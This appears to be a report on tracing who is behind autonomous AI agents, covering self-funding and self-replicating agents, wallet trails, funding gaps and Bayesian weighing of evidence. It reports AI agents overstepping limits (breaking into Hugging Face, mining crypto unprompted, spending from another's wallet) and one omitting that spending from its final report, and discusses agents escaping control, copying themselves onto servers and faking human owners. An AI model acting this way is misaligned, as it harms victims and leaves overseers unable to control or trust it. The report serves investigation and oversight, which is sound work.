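An investigator who found no operator in mid-July would have had good reason to think that nobody was choosing the agents' individual steps. But finding no operator would be about equally likely (a likelihood ratio close to 1) whether a company's agent had exceeded its task or an agent had escaped everyone's control. Anyone who concluded from it that no organisation was accountable would have overlooked a company that owned the agents, had the records and could shut the tests down.

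## What changes when an AI agent funds itself

OpenAI was paying for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so there was a company to find even though nobody there had chosen the attack. An agent that pays its own bills would have no such payer. It would keep running for as long as it could cover its costs, even if its deployer lost interest, went to prison or died.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can acquire and spend what it needs to keep running, without needing human involvement. The paper describes four levels of independence. The last column of the table below adds what each level would mean for an investigator.

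| Level | What the agent can do | How someone could stop it | Where the bills lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using accounts and money from a sponsor | End the program or cancel its credentials | To the sponsor |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services and cover its costs from income | Shut down the server or account it depends on | To the agent's own wallet |
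| 3. Persistent | Rent new servers and start copies of itself there | Remove copies faster than new ones appear | To a growing family of wallets and accounts |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own code and strategy when conditions change | No single company could | To the same family, running code its deployer may not recognise |

A self-funding agent reaches at least level 2. It may still be easy to stop, because a hosting company can switch off its server no matter how much money the agent has.

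### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding if its expected revenue at least equals its operating cost over a chosen period, such as a week:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the expected revenue. The costs are:

- C_inf, the cost of running the model, either per token or by the hour on a rented processor
- C_tool, the cost of outside tools and services, such as paid data
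- C_cloud, the cost of servers and storage
- C_tx, the fees for cryptocurrency transactions
- C_retry, the cost of failures and repeated attempts

The paper mentions model calls under both of the first two headings, so anyone using the formula has to avoid counting them twice.

People can easily underestimate how much money agents waste. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that had wallets and could buy data. The agents paid again in 52 of the 108 encounters in which a seller asked for a second payment for data they had already bought.

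The choice of period also matters. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency for AI agents, describes an agent's treasury with a simple equation:

next balance = current balance + revenue − operating cost

Suppose an agent costs $10 a day to run and earns $310 on the last day of each month. It breaks even over 30 days, but it needs nearly $300 in hand to reach its first payday. Somebody has to supply that money, or the agent has to take it from someone.

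### When copies outnumber removals

An agent at level 2 depends on one server or account. Qu and colleagues think it becomes hard to get rid of once it can copy itself fast enough:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The first term is the rate at which new working copies appear, and the second is the rate at which hosting companies, police or others remove them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each copy on average starts another every 20 days and lasts 30 days before someone removes it. The condition holds, and the expected number of copies doubles about every 42 days. But a single copy may be removed before it starts another. In the simplest model, with constant rates and independent copies, the chance that a family starting from one copy eventually dies out is λ_takedown/λ_spawn, which is two-thirds here. With ten copies, the chance is only about 2%, so it is much better to find such an agent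 early.

Copying also raises the break-even point. If each new copy needs $60 for a server and starting money, a copy that reproduces every 20 days has to earn another $3 a day.

### Three wallet arrangements and their trails

Qu and colleagues describe three ways an agent's copies and its developer could divide the money. Each would leave a different pattern on a public ledger.

**Independent wallets.** Each copy keeps everything it earns, and the developer receives nothing. If an agent used bitcoin to buy a server for a second agent, the ledger would show a payment to the hosting company and probably a transfer of starting money to the second agent's wallet. An investigator could trace such transfers from later copies back to the first wallet and whoever funded it, but would find no payments to a person after that initial funding. The trail gets longer with every generation, and each transfer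 could also be an ordinary payment between unrelated agents.

In a shared-wallet setup, the developer sets up one wallet that all the copies pay into and draw from. The payment trail is much shorter, because every copy leads to the same address. The developer can take profits from the wallet, and could hinder all the copies by emptying it. A withdrawal to an exchange account would be good evidence of a human beneficiary. But a payment from the wallet does not show who made it, since the developer and every copy may be able to sign transactions.

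**A private wallet with a share for the developer.** Each copy of the agent has a private wallet for its own costs. When the balance passes a threshold, the copy sends part of the surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. If the threshold were $500 and the share 20%, a copy with $800 would send $60. An investigator might work out this rule from repeated transfers and then find other copies that follow it. The investigator should watch the second wallet for cash-outs, although it could turn out to be the agent's own savings.

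Qu and colleagues expect the shared and profit-sharing arrangements to appear first, because developers can make money from them. That would help investigators, since these arrangements also leave the clearest record of payments to a person. Independent wallets would suit someone running an experiment or someone who wanted no connection with the agent after its release.

Some agents could also have keys that their deployers cannot read. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes secure hardware in which an agent can generate and seal its own key, so nobody else can sign for it. A deployer who funded such a wallet might not control it later.

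### How close agents are to independence

Automaton is open-source software for agents that are meant to earn enough to cover their own costs. Its creator, Sigil, describes an automaton as a self-replicating agent that needs no human operator and stops existing if it cannot pay.

People connected to the project are still fairly easy to find. Sigil announced buying more servers for its cloud service, so a person was paying for at least some of the infrastructure. According to BestHub's *Automaton*, the first run of the software opens a set-up wizard that creates a wallet, obtains API keys and records an address for the agent's creator. Someone could enter a false address, but an investigator could also start from the wallet and keys. Sigil expected most attempts to fail, and TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises an interview with Sigil, describes the answers about which agents make money as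 deliberately vague.

Other agents have issued their own currencies. Hu and Fangting cite Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold wallets, create tokens to pay their costs and produce successors. Qu and colleagues consider systems like this fragile because most depend on a single source of income, usually "meme coins", which people buy mainly for amusement or speculation. An agent could fund years of operation from a successful coin without showing that it can do work anyone wants.

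*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a review by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents" that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its confinement and copy itself. The review reports that existing models can already make a working copy of themselves on the same machine, but that they could not yet complete every step of copying themselves onto outside servers, with identity checks a particular obstacle.

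That limit may not last. Allen and colleagues base it on earlier experiments, and they note that the length of the tasks agents can complete has been growing fast. The agents that broke into Hugging Face avoided identity checks by using other people's accounts, although they used those accounts for relays and storage, not to run copies of themselves.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a prototype agent, running on a public blockchain, that could be only a small step from funding itself. Its funder can still stop it by withholding money. The paper warns that the funder would lose this control if the agent both earned an income and controlled its own spending, and calls for a way to pause such an agent before anyone gives it both abilities.

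#### Whether agents can earn enough

In March 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that benchmarks showed agents earning enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks. But in April they cited one of the same benchmarks, the Remote Labor Index, as evidence that agents struggle, because leading agents completed only 2.5% of its freelance projects. Models have improved since then, so neither assessment is a good guide to what agents can do now.

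Both versions mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They put the running cost of MiniMax M2.5, an inexpensive model, at about $1 an hour. Running an agent continuously at that price would cost about $168 a week, leaving $32 for everything else. The earnings and the running cost come from different systems, but together they suggest that a cheap agent with modest earnings could be close to breaking even.

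### A month-long test with a real server bill

In August 2026, a developer in Poland gave an AI agent 21.50 USDC (about $21.50 in stablecoins), a server and the job of paying for itself. The developer described the result in a proposal on Manifund, a website where people raise money for projects.

After a month, the wallet held 22.61 USDC. The agent had added 1.11 USDC, or about $1.11, while the developer was paying roughly $10 a day for the server. The developer checked the balance on the blockchain but only estimated the server cost.

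The proposal puts the agent "roughly 125 times short", which does not follow from these figures. Thirty days at $10 comes to $300, about 270 times the $1.11. There are several ways to get 125:

- The calculation may have covered about 14 days, which would cost $140.
- The server may have cost about $4.60 a day over the full month.
- The agent may have received about $2.40 and spent $1.29 of it, since the change in a wallet's balance is income minus spending.

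The proposal dates from around the start of September, so 14 days would fit an agent that started in mid-August, but not the developer's statement that the test lasted a month. The shortfall could also be more than 270-fold, because the $10 is for the server, while the developer's budget for continuing the project also includes model calls.

Whichever figure is right, the agent earned far less than it cost to run. Its work wasn't obviously bad. It made 50 submissions for bounties, which are rewards for completing a posted task, and nobody had rejected any of them. Two won first place, one of them against 128 people. All its income came from bounties that humans had posted, and it never sold anything to a customer, so the prizes must have been tiny or largely unpaid at that point.

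#### Counting the buyers

The developer then checked whether other agents were buying anything. On 21 August, the registry of the agent payment system x402 listed 15,155 services, with about $32,000 of sales in 30 days. One gift-card service accounted for 68% of those sales, and the median listing earned two cents a month.

At that rate, an agent would need about 15,000 median listings, almost the whole registry, to pay for a $300 server. By 31 August the registry had shrunk to 14,441 listings. Another marketplace, OpenTask, had 290 agents offering services but had never recorded a contract. The developer had also published 12 small programs on the software marketplace Apify, and none had any users.

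The developer acknowledges that one agent run by one person can't show that agents in general are unable to earn a living. The proposal asks for $8,000 to continue the project for six months, so its author has a reason to make the question seem worth studying. But the wallet and the registry are public, so others can check them.

Later figures are larger but still low. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* counted 97,660 services with measured use on 5 December 2026, whose calls over 30 days were worth $87,487 at list price, or about 90 cents per service. The index covers more marketplaces than the August census and multiplies calls by advertised prices instead of counting payments, so comparing the two totals doesn't show how much the market has grown.

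### Experiments that spent more, and a business that earned more

Agents with more resources have not necessarily done better. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a small iPhone app for 24 hours. It gained five users, brought in no new revenue and lost $447.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They spent about $2,800 on model use and $360 on purchases, and found no customers. The only payment they received was $5 that an agent based on Grok sent to itself.

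Two of the agents also sent strangers unsolicited invoices for a total of $12,431. Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all. If about a quarter of that money had come in, the seven agents together would have covered their costs. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its income may drift into illegal work because it pays better, even if nobody planned that at launch.

*AI에 13만원 쥐어주고 “사업해봐” 시켰더니…10개월 만에 4억 벌어왔다* (이, 2026) reports that an American operations manager gave an OpenClaw agent $100 and told it to start a business. About ten months later, the business, Heyron, had taken in $326,618, with 531 paid subscriptions. The figures come from a service that checks revenue through the payment company Stripe. Revenue had fallen to $15,282 in the most recent 30 days, less than half the monthly average.

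Heyron doesn't show that an agent can operate without a person, because its founder announced the experiment on TikTok, talked to the agent through Telegram, received a report from it every morning and paid $200 a month for its Claude subscription. The cost of serving 531 subscribers could also be substantial, so the revenue can't be treated as profit. An investigator could easily find the founder, who is the only person listed as working for the business.

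### Working out the funding gap

The funding gap is an operation's estimated running costs minus its known income. A positive gap means that someone else is paying or that the agent is using stolen resources.

| Case | Period | Known or estimated costs | Income from others | Funding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund test | 30 days | $300 for the server | $1.11 | About $299 |
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | 24 hours | $447 | $0 | $447 |
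| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | 72 hours | About $3,160 | $0 | About $3,160 |
| Heyron | Most recent 30 days | At least $200 | $15,282 | Unknown, but probably negative |

The first three results correctly point to a sponsor. The developer in Poland paid for the first agent, and Bottleneck Labs paid for the others.

The Manifund wallet would have been misleading on its own, because its balance rose during the month but the server bill never went through it. Someone looking only at the ledger could have concluded that the wallet belonged to a small but profitable agent. The test is useful because investigators start from what the operation must have cost and look for the source of that money.

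Costs and income are both uncertain, so an investigator who concludes that an agent had a sponsor should test that conclusion with the figures least favourable to it. In the Manifund case, the lowest cost consistent with the proposal is about $139 and the highest income about $2.40. Even if the agent had also spent its entire starting balance of $21.50, another $115 would have had to come from somewhere else, so the uncertainty in the figures doesn't change the conclusion that there was a sponsor.

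A sponsor does not necessarily control the agent. If donors on Manifund gave the developer the $8,000, they would be helping to pay the agent's bills but could not sign in to its server or tell it what to do. An investigator who found their payments could treat them as witnesses, but would still need to find out who received the money.

A negative funding gap doesn't show that an agent is independent, since most successful companies have one. Heyron's income comfortably exceeds the cost of the agent's subscription, but a person owns the business.

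### When the funding gap misleads

An agent could meet the break-even condition by stealing. Anthropic tested models from 2025 in a simulation with 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts, which are programs that hold or move money on a blockchain. Two models found new weaknesses and produced attacks that would have taken $3,694. GPT-5 did this at a cost of $3,476 in model use, so its profit would have been $218, or about 6%. Newer and cheaper models would probably have a larger margin.

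**Stolen computing power.** The operation's running costs exceed its income, but the payer may be the owner of a hijacked cloud account or a stolen API key. An investigator who estimates $5,000 of running costs and finds no income has good reason to look for a payer, and should then check whether that payer is a victim.

**Old reserves.** An agent that costs $10 a day could run for 1,000 days on $10,000 without earning anything. Someone must have supplied the money, but perhaps three years ago, so the funding doesn't show whether that person is still involved. Investigators can use the treasury equation to check for this. If the wallet's balance falls each month by roughly the month's costs, the agent is running on savings. Anyone can revive a bankrupt agent by sending it money, as Hu and Fangting also point out, so the new payer could be a stranger.

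**Unseen wallets.** Unseen income makes an independent agent appear to have a sponsor, while unseen connections between wallets can make a sponsored agent appear independent. The Grok agent's $5 payment to itself was easy to spot, but a deployer who bought the agent's services through another wallet would look like an unrelated customer. Before counting a payment as income, an investigator should ask who made it and what they received.

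**Subsidised prices.** Some agents may pay much less for computing than it costs to provide. Wu found that Chutes, part of a decentralised computing network, paid its providers 20 to 40 times more in tokens than it earned from customers. If an agent used such a service, an estimate based on ordinary cloud prices would greatly overstate the gap between its income and its spending. The token rewards would cover part of the computing cost, but the people behind them would have no particular connection to the agent.

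Given these problems, a positive gap is good evidence that resources came from somewhere else but fairly weak evidence that a person is directing the agent today.

### Agents that sought resources they did not need to buy

In two cases from AI laboratories, an agent tried to get money although an organisation was already paying for everything. An agent that seeks money therefore doesn't necessarily have to support itself.

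Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* describes ROME, an agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team was training. ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency, which means using computers to earn newly issued coins, and set off internal security alarms. The researchers reported that it did this without being prompted to. They then tightened the restrictions on the agent and changed its training.

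An outsider who found coins from such an episode might suspect that a criminal was using Alibaba's computers, or that an agent was raising money to escape. ROME's motive is hard to establish, but it did not need the money to cover its running costs. The security alarms were better evidence than the coins would have been, because they led to the training run that produced the behaviour.

The second case involved an internal OpenAI research model. According to Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026), someone asked the model on 26 June to update a trading app and get it running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. This required fees in test tokens, which have little real-world value. The model had no permission to spend any, but it paid the fees from a wallet that was not its own and did not mention this in its final report.

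OpenAI found out on 25 September, 91 days later, during an audit of earlier runs. It has since added protections against models connecting to the internet during similar tests and expanded its monitoring.

A payment from that wallet would have led to its owner or to anyone else who could use it. The wallet's recovery phrase, which works like a password, was public, so even the owner's identity would have proved very little. OpenAI's internal logs showed that the model had considered whether it had permission and decided that spending the tokens was acceptable, which no payment record could have shown. The model sought funds to finish its task and had no bills of its own, so seeking them was not a sign that it lacked a sponsor.

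### What would disappear

If an agent funded itself, investigators would lose the trails that depend on a person continuing to pay. There would be no monthly charge on a person's card for the cardholder to notice. The agent could renew its own server and domain name, so a renewal would no longer show that a person still wanted the operation to continue. If a payment failed, the agent might be the only one to respond.

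Cash-outs could disappear too. An agent that keeps or spends everything it earns does not need to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money and may never use an exchange that checks identities. Investigators would then lose the chance to catch a person spending the proceeds.

The investigator could still observe the agent's purchases. The agent would have to send its requests to a model provider or hosting company, unless it ran the model on its own machines or stolen ones. But it would pay these companies in cryptocurrency and might never have given them a name.

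### What could remain

The start of an operation is harder to automate. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* gives the example of "Agent A", a coding agent that looks for freelance work. Its creator gives it $50 and walks away. At $10 a day, that $50 would last five days without income, so the creator might have to come back with more. Even if they never did, they would have left several traces:

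| What could remain | How it could lead to a person | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed money | The first deposit may come from an exchange account | The creator may have bought the coins from a stranger |
| First deployment | The first server may have a sign-up record and a home IP address | The logs may have expired, or the account may belong to a victim |
| Code and instructions | They may match the creator's other work or reveal what they wanted | The code may be a public template, or the agent may have rewritten it |
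| Early accounts | A phone number, bank account or email address may belong to the creator | The agent may have replaced the accounts |
| Hired people | They may know who contacted them and how they were paid | They may have dealt only with the agent |

The seed payment is probably the most durable of these, because it stays on the public ledger. But if an agent ran for seven years before anyone investigated it, the exchange might have deleted the customer file that linked the payment to a named person.

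Most harnesses resend an agent's instructions to the model provider with every request, so an agent whose creator left two years ago might still be sending the creator's own words several times a minute. An investigator who obtained one recent request could learn what the creator had asked for, unless the agent had since changed its instructions.

The earliest accounts are useful evidence of a human because agents still need help setting some of them up. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a business run by an AI, with a $100 budget and a target of $10,000 in 60 days. It had earned nothing by the second day. A human set up the accounts, including the banking arrangements that an AI legally could not make, and supplied a prepaid card before stepping back. If the business later supported itself, the records of that setup would still lead to that person.

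An agent could also pay people to do what it can't. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a service through which agents can hire humans for physical tasks. A worker might collect a parcel, open an account or appear on camera for an identity check. Investigators could mistake this worker for the person behind the operation, especially if they can find no one else. The worker's messages and payments may help, but they could lead only back to the agent.

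### A staged or abandoned agent

A criminal who wants to avoid blame has a reason to say that the agent acted alone, and businesses can profit from the same claim. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports on research into more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that involve AI agents. Most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that an agent was trading autonomously, although their tokens had a combined value of more than $3 billion. This shows that investors have put a lot of money into claims of autonomy that outsiders cannot confirm, but it doesn't show that people were secretly making the trades.

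Making an agent look self-funding may not take much effort. The deployer could leave the wallet alone for a while, or take profits through a company that sells the agent something, so that the payments look like running costs in the ledger. An investigator can compare what the agent bought with what it used. An agent that makes $50 worth of model calls a month and pays a small data company $4,000 for a report it never opens may be sending its profits to someone.

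Abandoning an agent takes even less effort. Hu and Fangting point out that the blockchain doesn't record when an owner dies, loses the key or stops caring. The wallet keeps paying and the agent keeps working. Organisations can also lose track of agents. Reid and colleagues warn that copies an organisation believes it has shut down could persist as a "shadow population", whose actions could still be attributed to whoever first deployed them.

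Suppose investigators find an agent that has been stealing small amounts of cryptocurrency for a year. It covers its own costs, and nobody seems to have taken any money out. There are three main possibilities. The figures here are invented:

| Explanation | Probability before looking at the wallet | Chance of a year without cash-outs | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal still directs the agent | 70% | 25% | 39% |
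| A criminal launched it and left | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| It escaped from a legitimate deployer | 5% | 90% | 10% |

Because nobody is collecting profits from the wallet, a criminal is much less likely to still be in charge. But the chance that a criminal launched the agent falls only from 95% to 90%. Investigators also can't use the ledger to distinguish an abandoned agent from an escaped one, because nobody collects the profits in either case. They need the early records for that. An instruction to steal would point to a criminal, while an ordinary task and a company's server would suggest an escape.

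For now, investigators should start by assuming that a human is probably involved. In every experiment described here in which an agent tried to earn money, a person or company supplied the funds and the first accounts, and none of the agents without a human manager came close to covering its costs. That could change quickly as models become cheaper and more capable, perhaps first for agents that steal, since they don't have to find customers.

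A deployer who walks away from an agent may still be responsible for it. Qu and colleagues want anyone who plays a material part in deploying a self-sovereign agent, or benefits from it, to keep some liability, especially if required safeguards are missing. US financial rules are less clear. Allen and colleagues note that prosecutions of cryptocurrency mixers have depended more on the continuing work of running a service than on having written the code. If an agent does that work, it is unclear whom the law would treat as the operator.

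An AI agent could also fake a human owner. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent whose blockchain's rules require it to have one. It buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the biometric checks and registers an owner who does not exist. Their scenario is fiction set in 2035, but the individual steps resemble what fraudsters already do with stolen and rented identities. An investigator who found a verified owner for such an agent would still need evidence that this person had ever made a decision about it.

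## Weighing the trails together

An invented owner may pass an identity check and still have no connection to the wallet, the server or the prompts. Investigators notice this sort of mismatch only when they put the trails side by side, and they then need a way to combine evidence that points in different directions. The standard rule is to start with the odds before looking at the records (the prior odds) and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence:

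posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ …

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 4 that a person is directing an agent. Investigators then find a withdrawal from the wallet (likelihood ratio 6) and a login from a home connection (likelihood ratio 5). The posterior odds are 1/4 × 6 × 5, or 7.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 88%. These figures, like all the probabilities in this section, are invented.

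The rule works only if the items are independent given each explanation. If investigators knew that a person was directing the agent, learning about the login should not change how likely they think the withdrawal is. The same must hold if they knew that nobody was directing it.

The prior odds should come from how similar cases turned out, but prejudice can distort them. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes a hypothetical case in which Saudi investigators trace an attack to a few local Shia activists. The investigators might be tempted to assume that Iran had given the order, even if the evidence did not fully support it. Writing down the prior odds before opening the records makes such prejudice easier for a colleague to spot.

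### One stolen identity is one piece of evidence

The most common mistake is counting the same fact several times. Suppose an agent's email address, cloud account and payment card are all in the name of a retired teacher, and investigators want to know whether she is behind the agent. They start with odds of 1 to 20 that she is. They think each match is ten times as likely if she is responsible as if she isn't, so they multiply by 10 three times and get odds of 50 to 1, or 98%.

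But a thief with a full set of her details would use them for all three. If investigators allow for this possibility, the second and third matches are almost certain whether or not she is guilty, so their ratios are close to 1. Only the first match changes the odds much, and the odds are then 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

Pieces of evidence can also partly overlap. If only half of the thieves who used her email address also had her card, the card would be about twice as likely to appear if she were responsible as if a thief were. That ratio of 2 would make the odds even. In general, each new ratio should be calculated given the earlier evidence.

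Investigators can check whether one event could have produced several of the items of evidence. For example, two security companies may have written separate reports about the same exposed server. A positive funding gap adds little evidence beyond the cloud bill if investigators calculated the gap from that bill.

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) offers a widely used way to record such evidence. It describes each step of an attack by its adversary, capability (the tools and techniques), infrastructure and victim, and gives each a separate confidence value. These values show which part of a case is weakest, but investigators still have to work out whether one mistake would undermine several parts.

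Evidence from different kinds of sources is more likely to be independent. Rid and Buchanan describe how investigators of Moonlight Maze, a set of intrusions into US government networks and universities discovered in 1998, supplemented forensic data with intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial or satellite images of suspected buildings. They checked the images for newly installed communications equipment, which an intruder could not have hidden by faking network traffic.

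### When investigators find no login

The likelihood ratio for a missing login depends on two probabilities. Let d be the probability that a person in control of an agent would log in to its server during the period in question. Let c be the probability that investigators would see such a login, which depends mostly on how many of the logs survive. They find one with probability d × c, so:

P(no login found, if a person is in control) = 1 − dc

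If nobody is in control, the simplest assumption is that no logins occur. Investigators are then certain to find none, so the likelihood ratio is 1 − dc.

| Chance a controller logs in (d) | Chance investigators see it (c) | Ratio for finding none | Probability of a controller, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | About 0.15 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | About 0.53 | 34% |

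The first two rows differ only in how many logs survive, and having more of them turns weak evidence against a controller into much stronger evidence. In the third row, the logs are as good as in the second, but a login was less likely because the person might instead have sent instructions through a chat app. Even with perfect logs, the ratio can't fall below 1 − d.

Some logins may occur even when nobody is in control, because the hosting company's staff might sign in or the agent might open a session that looks like a person's. If such logins occur with probability f when nobody is in control, the ratio for finding no login becomes (1 − dc)/(1 − fc). With d at 0.9, c at 0.95 and f at 0.2, this is about 0.18, close to the 0.15 obtained when f is zero. The change matters much more if investigators do find a login. It would prove that someone was in control if f were zero, but with f at 0.2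 it favours control by only 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1.

### An invented case, from registration to wallet

An agent breaks into a furniture wholesaler's systems, copies its price lists and customer records, and moves $9,000 in stablecoins out of its wallet. Three weeks later, investigators have the following:

- The agent's email address, cloud account and model provider account all name a small furniture shop, which exists. The cloud bill went to the shop's card. This is one item of evidence, for the same reason as the teacher's three matches.
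- The provider's usage records show twelve days of model calls with no long break. The provider has already deleted the prompts.
- The surviving login records cover about 30% of the period and contain no logins.
- The $9,000 has not moved since the theft.

The shop may have opened the accounts itself, perhaps to have an agent monitor competitors' prices, or a thief may have used the shop's details. The table gives an invented probability for each item under each of the four explanations from the start of this report.

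| | A person directs it now | A person launched it and left | An organisation's agent exceeded its task | No person has control any longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 45% | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| The shop opened the accounts | 10% | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| *Or:* a thief used the shop's details | 40% | 40% | 1% | 20% |
| Twelve days of calls without a long break | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
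| No login in the surviving records | 73% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Money untouched for three weeks | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The 73% and 85% both come from the login formula, and the 85% also assumes an even chance that the shop's staff would have logged in. An agent without a controller gets only 50% in the last row because it might have spent the money on its own running costs.

The probability of each of the four explanations is the product of the numbers in its column, divided by the sum of all four products. If the shop opened the accounts, the product for the third column, in which an organisation's agent exceeded its task, is 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.147. The four products add up to about 0.174, so the probability of that explanation is about 84%.

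| What investigators assume about the accounts | A person directs it now | A person launched it and left | An organisation's agent exceeded its task | No person has control any longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop opened them | 4% | 8% | 84% | 3% |
| A thief used the shop's details | 29% | 64% | 2% | 4% |
| They don't know which | 12% | 27% | 56% | 4% |

(The rows add up to 99% because of rounding.)

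Changing that one assumption lowers the probability of the third explanation from 84% to 2%. Finding out whether the shop's bank received a fraud report before the break-in is therefore the investigators' most useful next step, and would help more than another week on the ledger. If they had counted the email address, the account and the card as three separate pieces of evidence, they would have put the shop's agent at 99% and might not have checked.

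The items in this case are somewhat dependent on each other. A person who lets an agent run for twelve days without a break probably also logs in less often than most people, so 73% is too low for the first column. Raising it to 90% would increase the probability that a person is directing the agent from 29% to 34% in the stolen-identity version, a small change compared with the effect of the theft.

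### What to look for in each trail

The figures will differ in every real case, but some signs are usually worth more than others:

| Trail | Best sign of a person | Best sign against one | Usual false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | A phone number or recovery address that someone has used for years in ordinary life | Little, since either a person or an agent can invent a name | The person named on the account runs the agent |
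| API keys and provider logs | Corrections and approvals, at a human pace | A complete set of prompts with no instruction after the first | The owner of the key sent the requests |
| Cloud bills | Someone signs in from home to fix a problem | A payment fails, nobody reacts and the server shuts down | Whoever paid knew what the agent was doing |
| Cryptocurrency | Most of the proceeds go on someone's personal spending | Years of income that pay only for running costs | An untouched wallet has no owner |
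| Control links | Logins from a home connection, or alerts sent to someone's phone | Complete records of every route to the agent, with no human contact | No login on one server means that nobody is in charge |

The signs against a person are mostly signs that nobody is directing the agent now. They say little about who launched it.

The Diamond Model makes a related distinction between the adversary's operator, who carries out the intrusion, and its customer, who stands to benefit. They may be the same person. Caltagirone and colleagues assumed in 2013 that the operator was human, but an AI agent can now do much of that job. When it does, the customer is the more useful person to look for, and payments are often the best place to start. Caltagirone and colleagues also warn that victims typically mistake an intermediary's infrastructure for the adversary's. An outsider following the trails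 from Hugging Face would have made the same mistake.

### When someone plants the evidence

The false leads so far have mostly been accidental. Someone may also create them deliberately by planting an identity to incriminate a rival, writing code comments in a foreign language, or making an operation look as if no human was involved.

The possibility that a clue was planted limits its strength as evidence. Suppose someone plants Russian comments in 5 of every 100 attacks by attackers who don't speak Russian. Finding Russian comments then can't favour a Russian-speaking attacker by more than 20 to 1. A hundred comments are hardly stronger evidence than one, because the same impostor could have written them all.

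It is hard to say how often people plant false clues. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of Mandiant, suggested that states may avoid posing as one another because they don't want everyone to start doing it, according to SC Magazine's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*. A ransomware gang has no such reason to hold back. The Cipher Brief points out that a false flag may be meant only to make the public doubt the attribution, since intelligence services have other sources. A planted clue can therefore work even if experts see through it.

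#### Cheap signs

Investigators widely use language and working hours as evidence, but Rid and Buchanan consider both easy to fake. One of their examples is Careto, a spying program that the Russian security company Kaspersky described in 2014. Its code came from machines with Spanish settings and contained slang that Kaspersky thought non-native speakers would very rarely use. The argument would be weaker today, for the same reason as with exploit_agent's Russian comments.

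A pattern of working hours is even easier to fake. US prosecutors alleged that Chinese military hackers switched off their control servers' automatic check-ins at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a pattern that matched business hours in Shanghai. An operator can give an AI agent the same timetable with one line in a scheduler.

A quick reaction to publicity is also somewhat weaker evidence of a human than it used to be. Careto's operators dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. In 2014 that suggested that people were following the news and could act fast, but an AI agent can now watch for reports about the operation and shut down its servers.

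#### Costly signs

A sign is harder to fake if the deceiver would have to give up something they want or start faking it years earlier. The man who ran the drug market Silk Road used the same username to advertise the site in January 2011 and to ask for technical help that October, in a post that included an email address with his real name. The FBI arrested him in October 2013, so anyone trying to frame him would have had to plant that post about two years earlier.

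Scarce material can also be good evidence. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important code that was not widely available. The equivalent for an AI agent might be an unpublished harness, but it would lose its value as evidence if it leaked.

Old personal photographs used to be hard to fake. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used details in an online photo album to trace the handle "cpyy" to Chen Ping, and then to a Chinese army building in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, although staff at FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online personas. An image generator can now produce a similar album in an afternoon. Investigators should give more weight to the hosting company's record of when someone uploaded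 the pictures, because someone faking the album can't edit that record.

#### Staged autonomy

A criminal who wants investigators to blame a runaway agent can delete the login records, send instructions by another route and leave a file on the server with orders for the agent to act without human help. All of this is easy to do, so it should not much change an investigator's estimate of whether a human was behind the operation.

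Leaving the money alone is a much greater sacrifice. A thief who never collects the proceeds has given up the usual reason for stealing, though a spy or a vandal might not care. Similarly, if the agent spends four days attacking the wrong company and nobody corrects it, a hidden director has either accepted the waste or wasn't watching. The strongest evidence of autonomy is therefore a long period in which a person had good reasons to intervene but did not, according to records that the person could not alter.

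### Do the numbers give false precision?

Many people who do attribution work dislike putting numbers on their judgements. Rid and Buchanan argue that no purely technical routine can calculate or quantify an attribution, and that a formal method can hide a lack of insight. They warn of "faux-precision" and think that even the Diamond Model's notation may suggest more exactness than analysts have. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) prefers words such as "likely" to percentages for a similar reason, since most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data.

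This objection is correct about the result. Nobody knows whether an untouched wallet has a 50% chance of appearing when a person directs an agent, so an investigator who reported "29.3%" in the furniture case would mislead the reader.

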